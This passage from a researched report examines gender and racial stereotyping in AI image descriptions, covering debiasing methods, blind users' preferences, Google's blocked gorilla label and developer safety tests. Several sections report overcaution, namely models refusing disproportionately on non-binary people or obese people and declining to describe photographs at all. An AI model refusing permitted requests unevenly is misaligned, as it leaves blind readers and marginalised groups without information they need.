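3. Average the vectors that produce fair answers, and separately average those that produce biased ones.
4. When the model answers new questions, remove the component along the biased average and strengthen the component along the fair one.

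The table shows the share of fair answers about gender for pictures from PAIRS, and accuracy on VQAv2, a general test of answering questions about images.

| Model | Fair answers before | Fair answers after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 55% | 68% | 77.92% | 77.63% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 77% | 84% | 79.85% | 79.79% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 70% | 82% | 78.63% | 78.45% |
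| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 75% | 86% | 80.12% | 80.01% |

Results for race also improved, by 5 to 11 percentage points on the same pictures. However, the method has two weights that must be set carefully. When the weights were low, Qwen2.5-VL-32B produced "genders are no not non-equal".

The published formula must be incomplete. Its last step projects the vector onto the fair average, which would leave only a multiple of that average and discard everything else about the picture and the question. A model altered this way could not have kept its accuracy on VQAv2, so the actual program must somehow keep the rest of the vector.

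The test also differs greatly from image description. Lan and colleagues told the models to treat the picture as a reference rather than strong evidence, then asked for opinions about whole groups. A model that learns to answer "both" to such questions may still describe a woman in scrubs as a nurse.

*debiaSAE* (2024) used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal vector into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. A developer can then turn individual features up or down. On VisoGender's pictures of one person, this raised the score of PaliGemma, PaliGemma2's predecessor, from 0.58 to 0.69, while prompts asking for fairness did not change the score. But the 0.69 comes from the best of several adjustments, chosen for that dataset, so the gain would probably be smaller on new pictures.

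### Choosing each word from several points of view

Xiao and colleagues' method, Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding (CED), changes how a model selects each word. It estimates what the model would have written if the person belonged to another group, then combines that with the model's output for the original image. CED edits the model's internal representation of the image because editing the photograph itself would be slow and could distort it.

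The researchers took 1,000 face pictures per group from public datasets. At each layer of the image encoder and the connecting layer, they trained a simple classifier to tell the groups apart. The classifier's weights give a direction d for moving from one group to the other.

**Create a counterfactual.** For a new picture, CED shifts the representation h away from the person's apparent group:

ĥ = h − α × g × σ × d

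Here g is a classifier's estimate of the original group, σ is the typical spread of values at that layer, and α sets the size of the shift. The researchers used four groups for race, so each picture has three counterfactuals.

The language model processes both versions. At several middle and late layers, CED converts the internal vectors into probabilities for the next word, then selects the layer where those probabilities differ most between the two versions.

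**Combine the scores.** For each possible word, CED takes a weighted average of its scores in the two versions at that layer. The weight for the original version is:

w = e^(−γu) / (e^(−γu) + e^(−γû)), where u = −p log p

Here p is the word's probability in the original version, û is u computed for the counterfactual, and γ controls how much the weights can differ.

To remove implausible words, CED discards any word whose probability in the original version is less than a tenth of the most likely word's, then selects from the rest.

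Suppose a model shown a woman in scrubs gives "nurse" a probability of 0.8 and "doctor" 0.2, and its counterfactual version gives them 0.4 and 0.6. With γ = 1 and log probabilities as the scores, the combined probability of "nurse" is about 63%. If the photograph had shown a man, the two sets of probabilities would have swapped places, and the result would still be 63%. CED therefore aims for the same answer whether a woman or a man is wearing the scrubs, as the definition of a stereotyped association requires, rather than for equal use of "nurse" and "doctor".

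Mixing the two versions could also obscure a person's visible gender. The last step gives some protection because it removes "man" if the original picture makes "woman" more than ten times as likely. Xiao and colleagues do not report how often CED gets gender wrong in descriptions.

The next table gives their main results for gender. Occupation bias is the average shift in percentage points when the person's gender changes. The word gap is the difference in how often stereotyped words appear in descriptions of women and men, multiplied by 1,000. MMBench is a general test of image understanding.

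| Model | Occupation bias | Word gap | MMBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 23.2 → 7.9 | 9.3 → 5.3 | 62.9% → 62.5% |
| Qwen3-VL | 15.7 → 4.1 | 11.7 → 6.5 | 83.9% → 81.7% |
| InternVL2 | 16.2 → 9.1 | 9.3 → 6.8 | 82.6% → 82.4% |

CED also reduced racial bias by 48% on average when models had to pick the face that matched a word. For the word "terrorist", LLaVA-1.5 chose Black faces 39% of the time and white faces 12% of the time without CED, compared with 29% and 25% with it.

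These results are better evidence about descriptions than most, because the word gap comes from free text about real photographs, although the photographs in the set, VisBias, are not matched. The occupation test used the ten most biased pairs of jobs from a larger benchmark, so the starting figures are higher than they would be for ordinary jobs. Xiao and colleagues tuned α separately for each model and dataset, using a tenth of the test data. A developer with a new task might not have suitable data for this tuning. The choice of α can affect the result considerably, as raising it from 3 to 9 increased the bias of LLaVA-1.5 by 2.75 points.

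The choice of layer matters more than the weighting. Combining the two versions at the final layer, instead of at the layer where they differ most, left LLaVA's occupation bias at 11.1. Raising γ from 0.25 to 4 only increased the bias from 7.86 to 7.99. The lowest γ, which makes the weights most nearly equal, did best, so a plain average would probably work just as well.

One printed example suggests that CED may introduce new errors. LLaVA's original description of a female CEO mentions a brown jacket and a white shirt and calls her "an attractive subject for the photo". The CED version drops "attractive" and calls her professional, but says she is wearing "a pink and white outfit". At least one description of her clothes must be wrong. If the shift in gender can change the reported colour of a jacket, a lower bias score may come with new hallucinations, which the study did not measure.

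CED increased the time LLaVA-1.5 took to write 128 tokens by 42%, from 5.49 to 7.80 seconds. That increase is for correcting gender bias. Correcting racial bias would take longer because the model has to process four versions of each picture. Asking the model to revise its first answer took 10.20 seconds and reduced bias much less.

### Rewriting the caption

The last chance to correct a caption is after the model has written it. LIBRA is a separate model that takes a picture and its caption and writes a less biased caption. It comes from the paper in which Hirota and colleagues distinguished context-to-gender from gender-to-context bias.

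Training a rewriter requires pairs of biased and unbiased captions, which nobody had collected. The researchers made them by adding bias to human captions from COCO:

- **Context-to-gender bias.** A classifier guesses the person's gender from a caption without its gender words. If it guesses wrong, the context suggests the other gender, so the researchers swap the gender word to match. For example, "a woman wearing a tie" becomes "a man wearing a tie".
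- **Gender-to-context bias.** The researchers hide 15% of a caption's words, other than gender words, and have the language model T5 fill the gaps. They keep the new caption only if it makes the correct gender easier to guess, with the classifier's probability for that gender rising by more than 0.2.

LIBRA also combines the two procedures. Its rewriter then learns to recover the original human caption from the picture and the biased caption. During training and use, LIBRA hides 20% of the input words, which forces the rewriter to rely on the picture instead of copying the text.

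LIBRA targets both gender errors and gender clues in the rest of the caption, because reducing one can worsen the other. On NIC+, an older captioning model, LIBRA reduced gender errors from 14.6% to 5.1% and LIC, the score for those clues, from 1.4 to 0.4. The Equalizer also reduced gender errors, but it raised LIC to 6.8.

The researchers applied the same rewriter to nine captioning models without retraining any of them. LIC fell for all nine, and gender errors fell for seven. The table shows four of the models.

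| Model | LIC | Gender errors | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIC | 0.5 → −0.3 | 23.6% → 5.7% | 21.6 → 24.2 |
| UpDn | 4.7 → 1.5 | 5.6% → 4.5% | 29.8 → 29.6 |
| OSCAR | 2.4 → 0.3 | 3.0% → 4.6% | 32.1 → 31.1 |
| GRIT | 3.1 → 0.7 | 3.5% → 4.1% | 31.5 → 30.6 |

LIBRA improved NIC's captions in every way, probably because it is a better captioner than NIC. Stronger models leave it fewer errors to correct, and its changes are more likely to make their captions worse. Many of LIBRA's gender errors occurred when the picture gave too little evidence of the person's gender. In one case, OSCAR correctly called a distant skateboarder a man, apparently by guessing from the skateboard, and LIBRA changed "man" to "girl", although "person" would have been safer than either word.

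A control experiment suggests that the carefully biased training captions explain only part of LIBRA's improvement. Hirota and colleagues trained another rewriter on captions with random errors. It reduced UpDn's LIC from 4.7 to 2.2, more than three-quarters of LIBRA's improvement, but reduced OSCAR's only from 2.4 to 2.0. It also increased gender errors for both models.

Some of LIBRA's changes replace a loaded phrase with a fair description, such as "short skirt" with "tennis outfit". Others are harder to defend. Hirota's doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Mitigating Societal Bias in Image Captioning* (2025), lists the change from "a woman in a black and white dress" to "a woman in a black and white hat" among the successes. "Dress" does reveal gender, but if the woman is wearing one, the edit removed a true detail. LIC rewards both kinds of change equally.

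Hirota also warns that the method may not work for race, which captions mention less often and less directly than gender. The rewriter was trained on single-sentence captions, so a developer would need a new rewriter for the long descriptions that current models write.

### What each method needs

| Method | Access to the model | What someone must name | Extra work when running |
|---|---|---|---|
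| Projection, WRING | Embeddings | The groups or feature to neutralise | Very little |
| RES-FAIR | Internal vectors | Fair and biased answers | Adjustments in several layers |
| CED | Image representations and word scores | Groups, with labelled faces | 42% more time for gender |
| LIBRA | None beyond the caption | Gender words | A second model for every caption |

Only LIBRA could work with a commercial model used over the internet, because it needs just the picture and the caption. The others need access that companies seldom give to outsiders.

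All four methods depend on a list of groups, features or words that someone has drawn up, so none of them would correct an association that nobody had noticed. An example would be a model that mentions a gun when the image shows a baseball bat, regardless of who is holding it.

### Does this remove the association or only hide it?

Critics of projection argue that it hides bias instead of removing it. *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away* (2022) cites Gonen and Goldberg's finding that gender bias survives in the distances between "neutralised" words. "Nurse" and "receptionist" may no longer point towards "woman", but they can remain close to each other and far from "engineer", because they share many other features associated with women in the training text. The paper rejects correcting embeddings for this reason.

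Repeating the projection until a classifier fails doesn't fully answer the criticism, because the classifiers in these methods are linear and can only compute weighted sums of an embedding's values. The language model that receives the image's embedding can combine those values in more complicated ways, so it may recover information the classifier couldn't.

A model can give a fair answer while still favouring one gender. Lan and colleagues measured this preference by comparing the probabilities that a model gave to "male" and "female", even when its answer was "both". For Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the average imbalance was equivalent to a split of about 74 to 26. RES-FAIR reduced it to about 62 to 38 and raised the share of fair answers to 86%. The correction therefore changed the underlying probabilities as well as the wording, but the model still favoured one gender in most of the cases where it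 answered fairly.

CED and LIBRA leave the model's weights unchanged, so the association returns when someone runs the model without the correction. This makes no difference to a blind user who reads only the corrected description, since the harm comes from the text. It matters more with an open model, which anyone can download and run uncorrected.

Retraining can't guarantee that bias is removed either, as LLaVA's small gains on unfamiliar concepts showed. A fairer test of any correction is whether it also reduces bias on tasks and groups it wasn't tuned for. CED reduced bias in occupation choices, face matching and free descriptions, a wider range of tasks than the other methods covered, but α was chosen separately for each task. Nobody has yet shown that a single value of α works for all three, or that correcting gender bias doesn't worsen descriptions of age, disability or body type.

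## What should a model say, and when should it decline?

To correct a stereotyped description, a developer has to decide what the model should have written. When a picture doesn't make a detail clear, such as a person's job, the model can guess, describe only what is visible, express uncertainty, or decline to answer.

Suppose a blind user asks about a photograph of a person with long hair who is wearing blue scrubs and a stethoscope and reading a clipboard. No name badge is visible.

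| Response | What the model might write | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | A nurse reading her patient's notes | The job, the gender and the notes could all be wrong, and the reader can't check |
| Describe only what is visible | A person with long hair and blue scrubs, a stethoscope round their neck, reading a clipboard | The reader has to draw conclusions from the few details the model chose |
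| State the uncertainty | The same, plus "probably a health worker, but the picture doesn't show which job they do" | Descriptions get longer, and frequent caveats become tiresome |
| Decline | I can't describe people in photographs | The reader learns nothing |

A model can also combine these responses, for example by describing the scrubs and declining only to name the job. Refusing the whole request avoids false statements, but it leaves someone who can't see the picture without a description they may need. Refusals can also be unequal: GPT-4o more often declined to characterise obese people than other people. Nor do refusals remove the association, since a photograph can still influence a model's answers to unrelated requests.

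### When is a guess good enough?

Facebook had to choose between these responses in 2016, when it began generating alt-text automatically for photographs on its platform. *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (Hanley, Barocas and colleagues, 2021) reconstructed Facebook's policy from public statements, without testing the system.

Facebook had annotators pick out the prominent things in randomly selected photographs, and kept the 200 most common concepts. It then removed 103 of them, including all words for gender and vague words such as "young". "Baby", "beard" and "jewelry" stayed. The system showed a concept only if its confidence was at least about 80%, or 98% for a few sensitive concepts.

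A simple calculation shows what such thresholds imply. Let p be the probability that a label is right, b the benefit of a correct label and h the harm of a wrong one. Showing the label does more good than harm on average if:

p × b > (1 − p) × h, which means p > h / (h + b)

A threshold of 80% implies that a wrong label does four times as much harm as a correct label does good. At 98%, it does 49 times as much harm. Hanley and colleagues don't report that Facebook calculated this, but any threshold implies a trade-off of this kind.

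A confidence threshold gives limited protection against stereotypes. If nine in ten women in scrubs were nurses, as in the earlier example, a model could assign 90% confidence to "nurse" from the scrubs and the person's apparent gender alone. The label would pass the 80% threshold even though nothing in the picture distinguishes a nurse from a doctor. A 98% threshold would block that label, but also many correct and harmless ones.

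Hanley and colleagues argue that accuracy is only one of three separate problems. Some categories, such as gender, have no fixed visible boundary, so better image recognition can't settle them. A detail may also be irrelevant or intrusive in context. For example, a model can reliably recognise a wheelchair, but whether to mention it depends on the picture and the reader.

Facebook also tried showing a confidence level with each label. Users found this "cumbersome and hard to interpret", so the company began every description with "Image may contain" instead. That phrase is easy to understand, but because it appears in every description, it doesn't show which labels are doubtful. A model that writes sentences can express doubt about a single claim, as in the scrubs example.

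### Trading one harm for another

Avoiding one kind of representational harm can cause another. Wang and colleagues took their five types from earlier work on image tagging, and all five could occur in a description of the person in scrubs:

- "A woman" imposes an identity if the model has only guessed the person's gender.
- Treating long hair as proof that someone is a woman presents a social convention as a fact of nature.
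- "Nurse" is a stereotype if the model chose it because the person looks female.
- Calling a hijab a hat would erase something associated with a group.
- "Girl" would demean an adult woman.

Writing "person" avoids misgendering someone, but in an article about women in surgery it also leaves out the reason the photograph is there. Deleting offensive words can cause a similar loss of information, because members of a group may use some of those words for themselves. Wang and colleagues warn that using a list to remove such words everywhere can erase the people they describe.

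Leaving people out of a description doesn't solve the problem either. Wang and colleagues count it as demeaning because it treats people as less than human.

Omissions can be stereotyped too. Wang and colleagues found that a captioning model called VinVL was less likely to mention a visible tie when the person in the picture was labelled female, even after they accounted for the size and position of objects. However, they examined up to 500 types of object and found gender differences for 23. About 25 in 500 would pass a 5% test by chance, so the result for ties is only suggestive.

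Human captions are not a safe standard to copy. Wang and colleagues searched COCO captions for four demeaning errors: calling women "girls", calling Black men "boys", calling Black people animals, and wrongly mentioning a weapon when the person was Black. They found 178 cases in the human captions and 27 in VinVL's, mostly women described as girls. COCO has five human captions per picture and VinVL generated only one, so the rates per caption may be similar.

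### What blind and low-vision people want to know

Bennett, Gleason and colleagues (2021), in *It’s Complicated*, interviewed 25 people who use screen readers, programs that read text aloud. All were people of colour, non-binary or transgender. The researchers chose them because image-recognition systems often misidentify these groups, so their views may not represent those of blind people in general.

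The participants wanted to know more about other people's appearance than descriptions usually included. Nineteen wanted this information when a conversation was about identity. One deafblind man described arguing online with an activist without knowing that she was a woman. She told him that he was talking to her the way men typically talk to women.

About half wanted to know who was represented in films, advertisements and other media. A similar number wanted to know who was in a group before deciding how openly to speak. Some needs were practical, such as finding out whether the model in a hair product advertisement had hair like theirs.

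Participants gave less information about themselves. Of the 21 who regularly posted photographs with descriptions, only three often mentioned their own race, gender and disabilities to people they knew. Most assumed their friends already knew what they looked like. The right amount of detail therefore depends on the reader as well as the picture.

When a describer can't ask the person in the photograph, 24 of the 25 participants preferred visible details, such as skin tone, hairstyle or a white cane, to labels for race, gender or disability. But one participant asked what "medium skin tone" means to someone who can't perceive colour. Some non-binary and transgender participants wanted descriptions to name their gender correctly, and two people thought that sighted describers who make assumptions should share those assumptions.

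Opinions about AI were more divided. Six participants wanted AI descriptions of race, gender and disability despite the risk of errors, nine described conditions that might ease their concerns, and ten remained sceptical. Twenty-four said people should control how AI systems describe them. One participant, who is neither a man nor a woman, had tried the description app Seeing AI on pictures of themselves, and it sometimes reported a 35-year-old woman and sometimes a 50-year-old man.

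Sighted people can't reliably guess what screen reader users want. *Accessibility of Profile Pictures* (Mott, Tang and Cutrell, 2023) found mismatches between the alt-text that sighted people would write for profile pictures and what those users prefer to know.

Some museums have detailed rules. The Cooper Hewitt design museum in New York recommends describing skin tone when it is clearly visible, and gender when it is "clearly performed and/or verifiable". Its example description of a portrait of Michelle Obama gives her name and skin tone. The museum offers a short description first and a longer one for visitors who want it.

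Museum staff can research each work, but nobody could do that for the images uploaded to Facebook, which Hanley and colleagues put at 350 million a day. A model can easily offer two levels of detail, however, and Facebook later let users expand its descriptions.

### Are physical descriptions neutral?

Describing only what is visible still requires choosing what to include. Hanley and colleagues give the example of a description that mentions only a person and red nail polish. A reader may infer the person's gender from the polish, whereas a sighted viewer would see many other cues, perhaps including a beard.

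In *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026) tested how strongly people associate such details with gender. They collected 316 phrases about physical features from language models, people and novels. Then 304 people in the United States rated how likely someone would be to say that a woman, a man or a non-binary person had each feature. Participants couldn't compare the genders directly because each of them rated a given phrase for only one gender.

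Participants associated 53% of the phrases significantly more strongly with one gender than with the others. Chance can't explain so many differences, but the percentage depends on which phrases the researchers collected. The other 47% may not all be neutral, because each phrase had only about 17 ratings per gender. Participants rated single phrases, so the study doesn't show what readers would conclude from a full description.

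Physical description therefore leaves much of the inference to the reader, as Hanley and colleagues also recognise. It still has an advantage over the model guessing, because the reader knows which details led to the conclusion. Many readers may infer from "long hair" that the person in scrubs is a woman, but they can also recognise that the description doesn't include the person's gender.

Wan and colleagues also put their questions to 16 language models, which declined to answer disproportionately often when the question concerned non-binary people. A model that answers questions about women and men but avoids those about non-binary people contributes to their erasure, even if its developers intend the refusals as caution.

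### Should descriptions ignore race?

One argument for leaving race out of descriptions is that a photograph can't establish it, because race depends partly on ancestry, culture and how people identify themselves. Descriptions can also overemphasise race. A sighted viewer may barely notice someone's skin colour, but a screen reader gives it the same prominence as everything else in the sentence. Some participants in Bennett and colleagues' study also worried that routinely mentioning race, gender and disability would encourage prejudice among blind readers.

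The main argument against leaving out race is equal access, since sighted people can see skin colour and draw their own conclusions. Some participants also said that people tend to assume someone is white unless told otherwise, so "a person in scrubs" may lead readers to imagine a white person. Race may also be essential to a picture's meaning, as in a photograph of a civil rights march.

Describing skin tone avoids claiming to know someone's ancestry or identity. Sina Bahram, an accessibility consultant who advised Cooper Hewitt, distinguishes skin colour, which can be seen, from ethnicity, which is inferred. Hanley and colleagues reply that the distinction is less clear than it looks, since people notice features such as skin tone partly because societies use them to divide people into groups. Some of Bennett and colleagues' participants also feared that the words "light" and "dark" would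 reinforce prejudice based on skin shade.

Human captioners and models tend to mention race more often for Black people than for white people, and neither side's arguments justify this. A consistent rule would describe skin tone for everyone in a picture or for no one. Where skin tone isn't essential to the picture, the model could leave it out of the short description and provide it on request, so users could still get the information without every description emphasizing race.

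### Google Photos and the blocked label

In June 2015, the software developer Jacky Alciné found that Google Photos had labelled pictures of him and a friend, both Black, as "gorillas". The label repeated a centuries-old racist insult. Google apologised and stopped the app from labelling anything as a gorilla.

The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023) reports a likely cause. Two former Google employees said that the training data contained too few photographs of Black people and too few staff had tested the feature before its release.

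To see whether Google had solved the problem, the newspaper's journalists searched a collection of 44 pictures of people, animals and objects. Google Photos found cats and kangaroos, but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys, although the collection included them all. Apple Photos also failed to find most primates. It returned a picture for "gorilla" only when the word appeared in it, as in one of Gorilla Tape. Both apps could find lemurs, which are more distantly related to humans.

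Amazon's app returned a mixture of primates for "gorilla". Microsoft's OneDrive found no animals at all, so a failed search does not prove that a company blocked the label. But a Google spokesman confirmed that the company had blocked labels for monkeys and apes, saying that the benefit "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Apple declined to comment.

Google Lens, which searches the web using a picture, didn't name gorillas either, but it did return photographs of other gorillas. This suggests that Google's software could recognise the animal and only the label was missing. It doesn't show whether the software had stopped confusing Black people with gorillas, and users can't test that because the label is blocked.

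The block also did not prevent errors in other products. Years after the Google Photos error, Google's Nest security camera mistook some Black people for animals during internal testing, according to a person who worked at the company. Google fixed that problem before users had access to the product. Models from other developers made similar errors in a 2024 test by Hazirbas and colleagues.

### Is blocking worth the cost?

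Margaret Mitchell, who joined Google after the incident and worked with the Photos team, supported removing the gorilla label "at least for a while". She argued that people rarely need it and that an error could do great harm. In the earlier formula, h is so much larger than b that almost no level of confidence is high enough to justify using the label.

It is also very hard to show that such an error has become rare enough. If a model makes no mistakes on n randomly chosen test pictures, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. To show that fewer than one picture in a million would wrongly get the label, a company would need to test the model on about three million pictures of Black people without an error. Even then, an app that processed 100 million such pictures could make up to 100 errors.

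These figures help explain why a temporary block can last for years, but the block makes it harder for users to find their photos. In *Can't find monkeys in photos on my device* (2019), a post on Apple's support forum, an iPhone user reported that a search for "monkey" found nothing, while a search for "animals" returned their pictures of monkeys. Sighted users can scroll through their albums instead, but a blind user may have no way to tell which photograph shows the gorilla without a label.

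Companies can also block words for much weaker reasons. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) describes a user who couldn't search their own photos for "cannabis" or "marijuana", although they said cannabis was legal where they lived. Searches for "beer" and "cigarette" worked, and searching for "hemp" brought up the cannabis pictures.

The "hemp" result points to a further problem for models that write descriptions. These models can use any word, so a developer who blocks "gorilla" must also consider "ape", "primate" and many longer phrases. Removing a word after the model has written it can also leave an ungrammatical sentence.

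Wang and colleagues mention a narrower option, which is to require more confidence before naming an animal when the picture also shows a person. Photographs of gorillas on their own would then keep their labels. But the rule works only if the system detects the person, and that detection may fail in the same cases where it mistakes someone for an animal. A developer would therefore need a separate person detector, tested across skin tones. Blocking the labels altogether makes sense as an emergency measure during that work, but it shouldn't be treated as a permanent fix.

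### What developers say and test

OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4V, a report on the model's risks and safety tests, defines ungrounded inferences as those "not justified by the information the user has provided", which for GPT-4V means the image and any text. Describing someone as a nurse would be ungrounded if it were based only on scrubs and apparent gender, but not if the person wore a badge with that job title.

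OpenAI tested GPT-4V for ungrounded inferences about people's traits. The GPT-4V system card also reports that the model refused more than 98% of requests to identify people, but that was a separate test and did not measure how often it declined to infer traits. OpenAI's later system card for GPT-4o lists bias and ungrounded inferences among the subjects explored by red-teamers, people who look for failures before release, but their work concentrated on risks from audio.

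The image-input tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measured how often the model responded safely to forbidden requests that combined text and images. Astra generally did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and a small decline on hate was not statistically significant. Wizwand's *Multimodal Safety Evaluation on ChatGPT image input safety evaluations*, a collection of scores from such tests, lists six categories: hate, extremism, illicit content, attack planning, self-harm and erotic content.

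A model could pass all six and still call the person in scrubs a nurse, because "describe this photograph" is not a forbidden request. OpenAI also reports that Astra refuses harmless requests less often than earlier models. That should help blind users, but it makes the accuracy of ordinary descriptions more important.

In 2020, Google stopped its Cloud Vision service from returning labels such as "man" and "woman", on the grounds that appearance doesn't establish a person's gender. By contrast, Amazon's Rekognition service still predicted "male" or "female" from a face as of April 2021. These policies apply to image-labelling services, so they don't show how the companies' newer models describe people.

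The DeepBias results offer only limited reassurance about Anthropic's Claude models. Claude Opus 4.7 usually declined to judge the person pictured, but it was choosing from a list that included the cautious answer. A request for a description doesn't list that option, so the same model may still write "nurse" when it describes the photograph.
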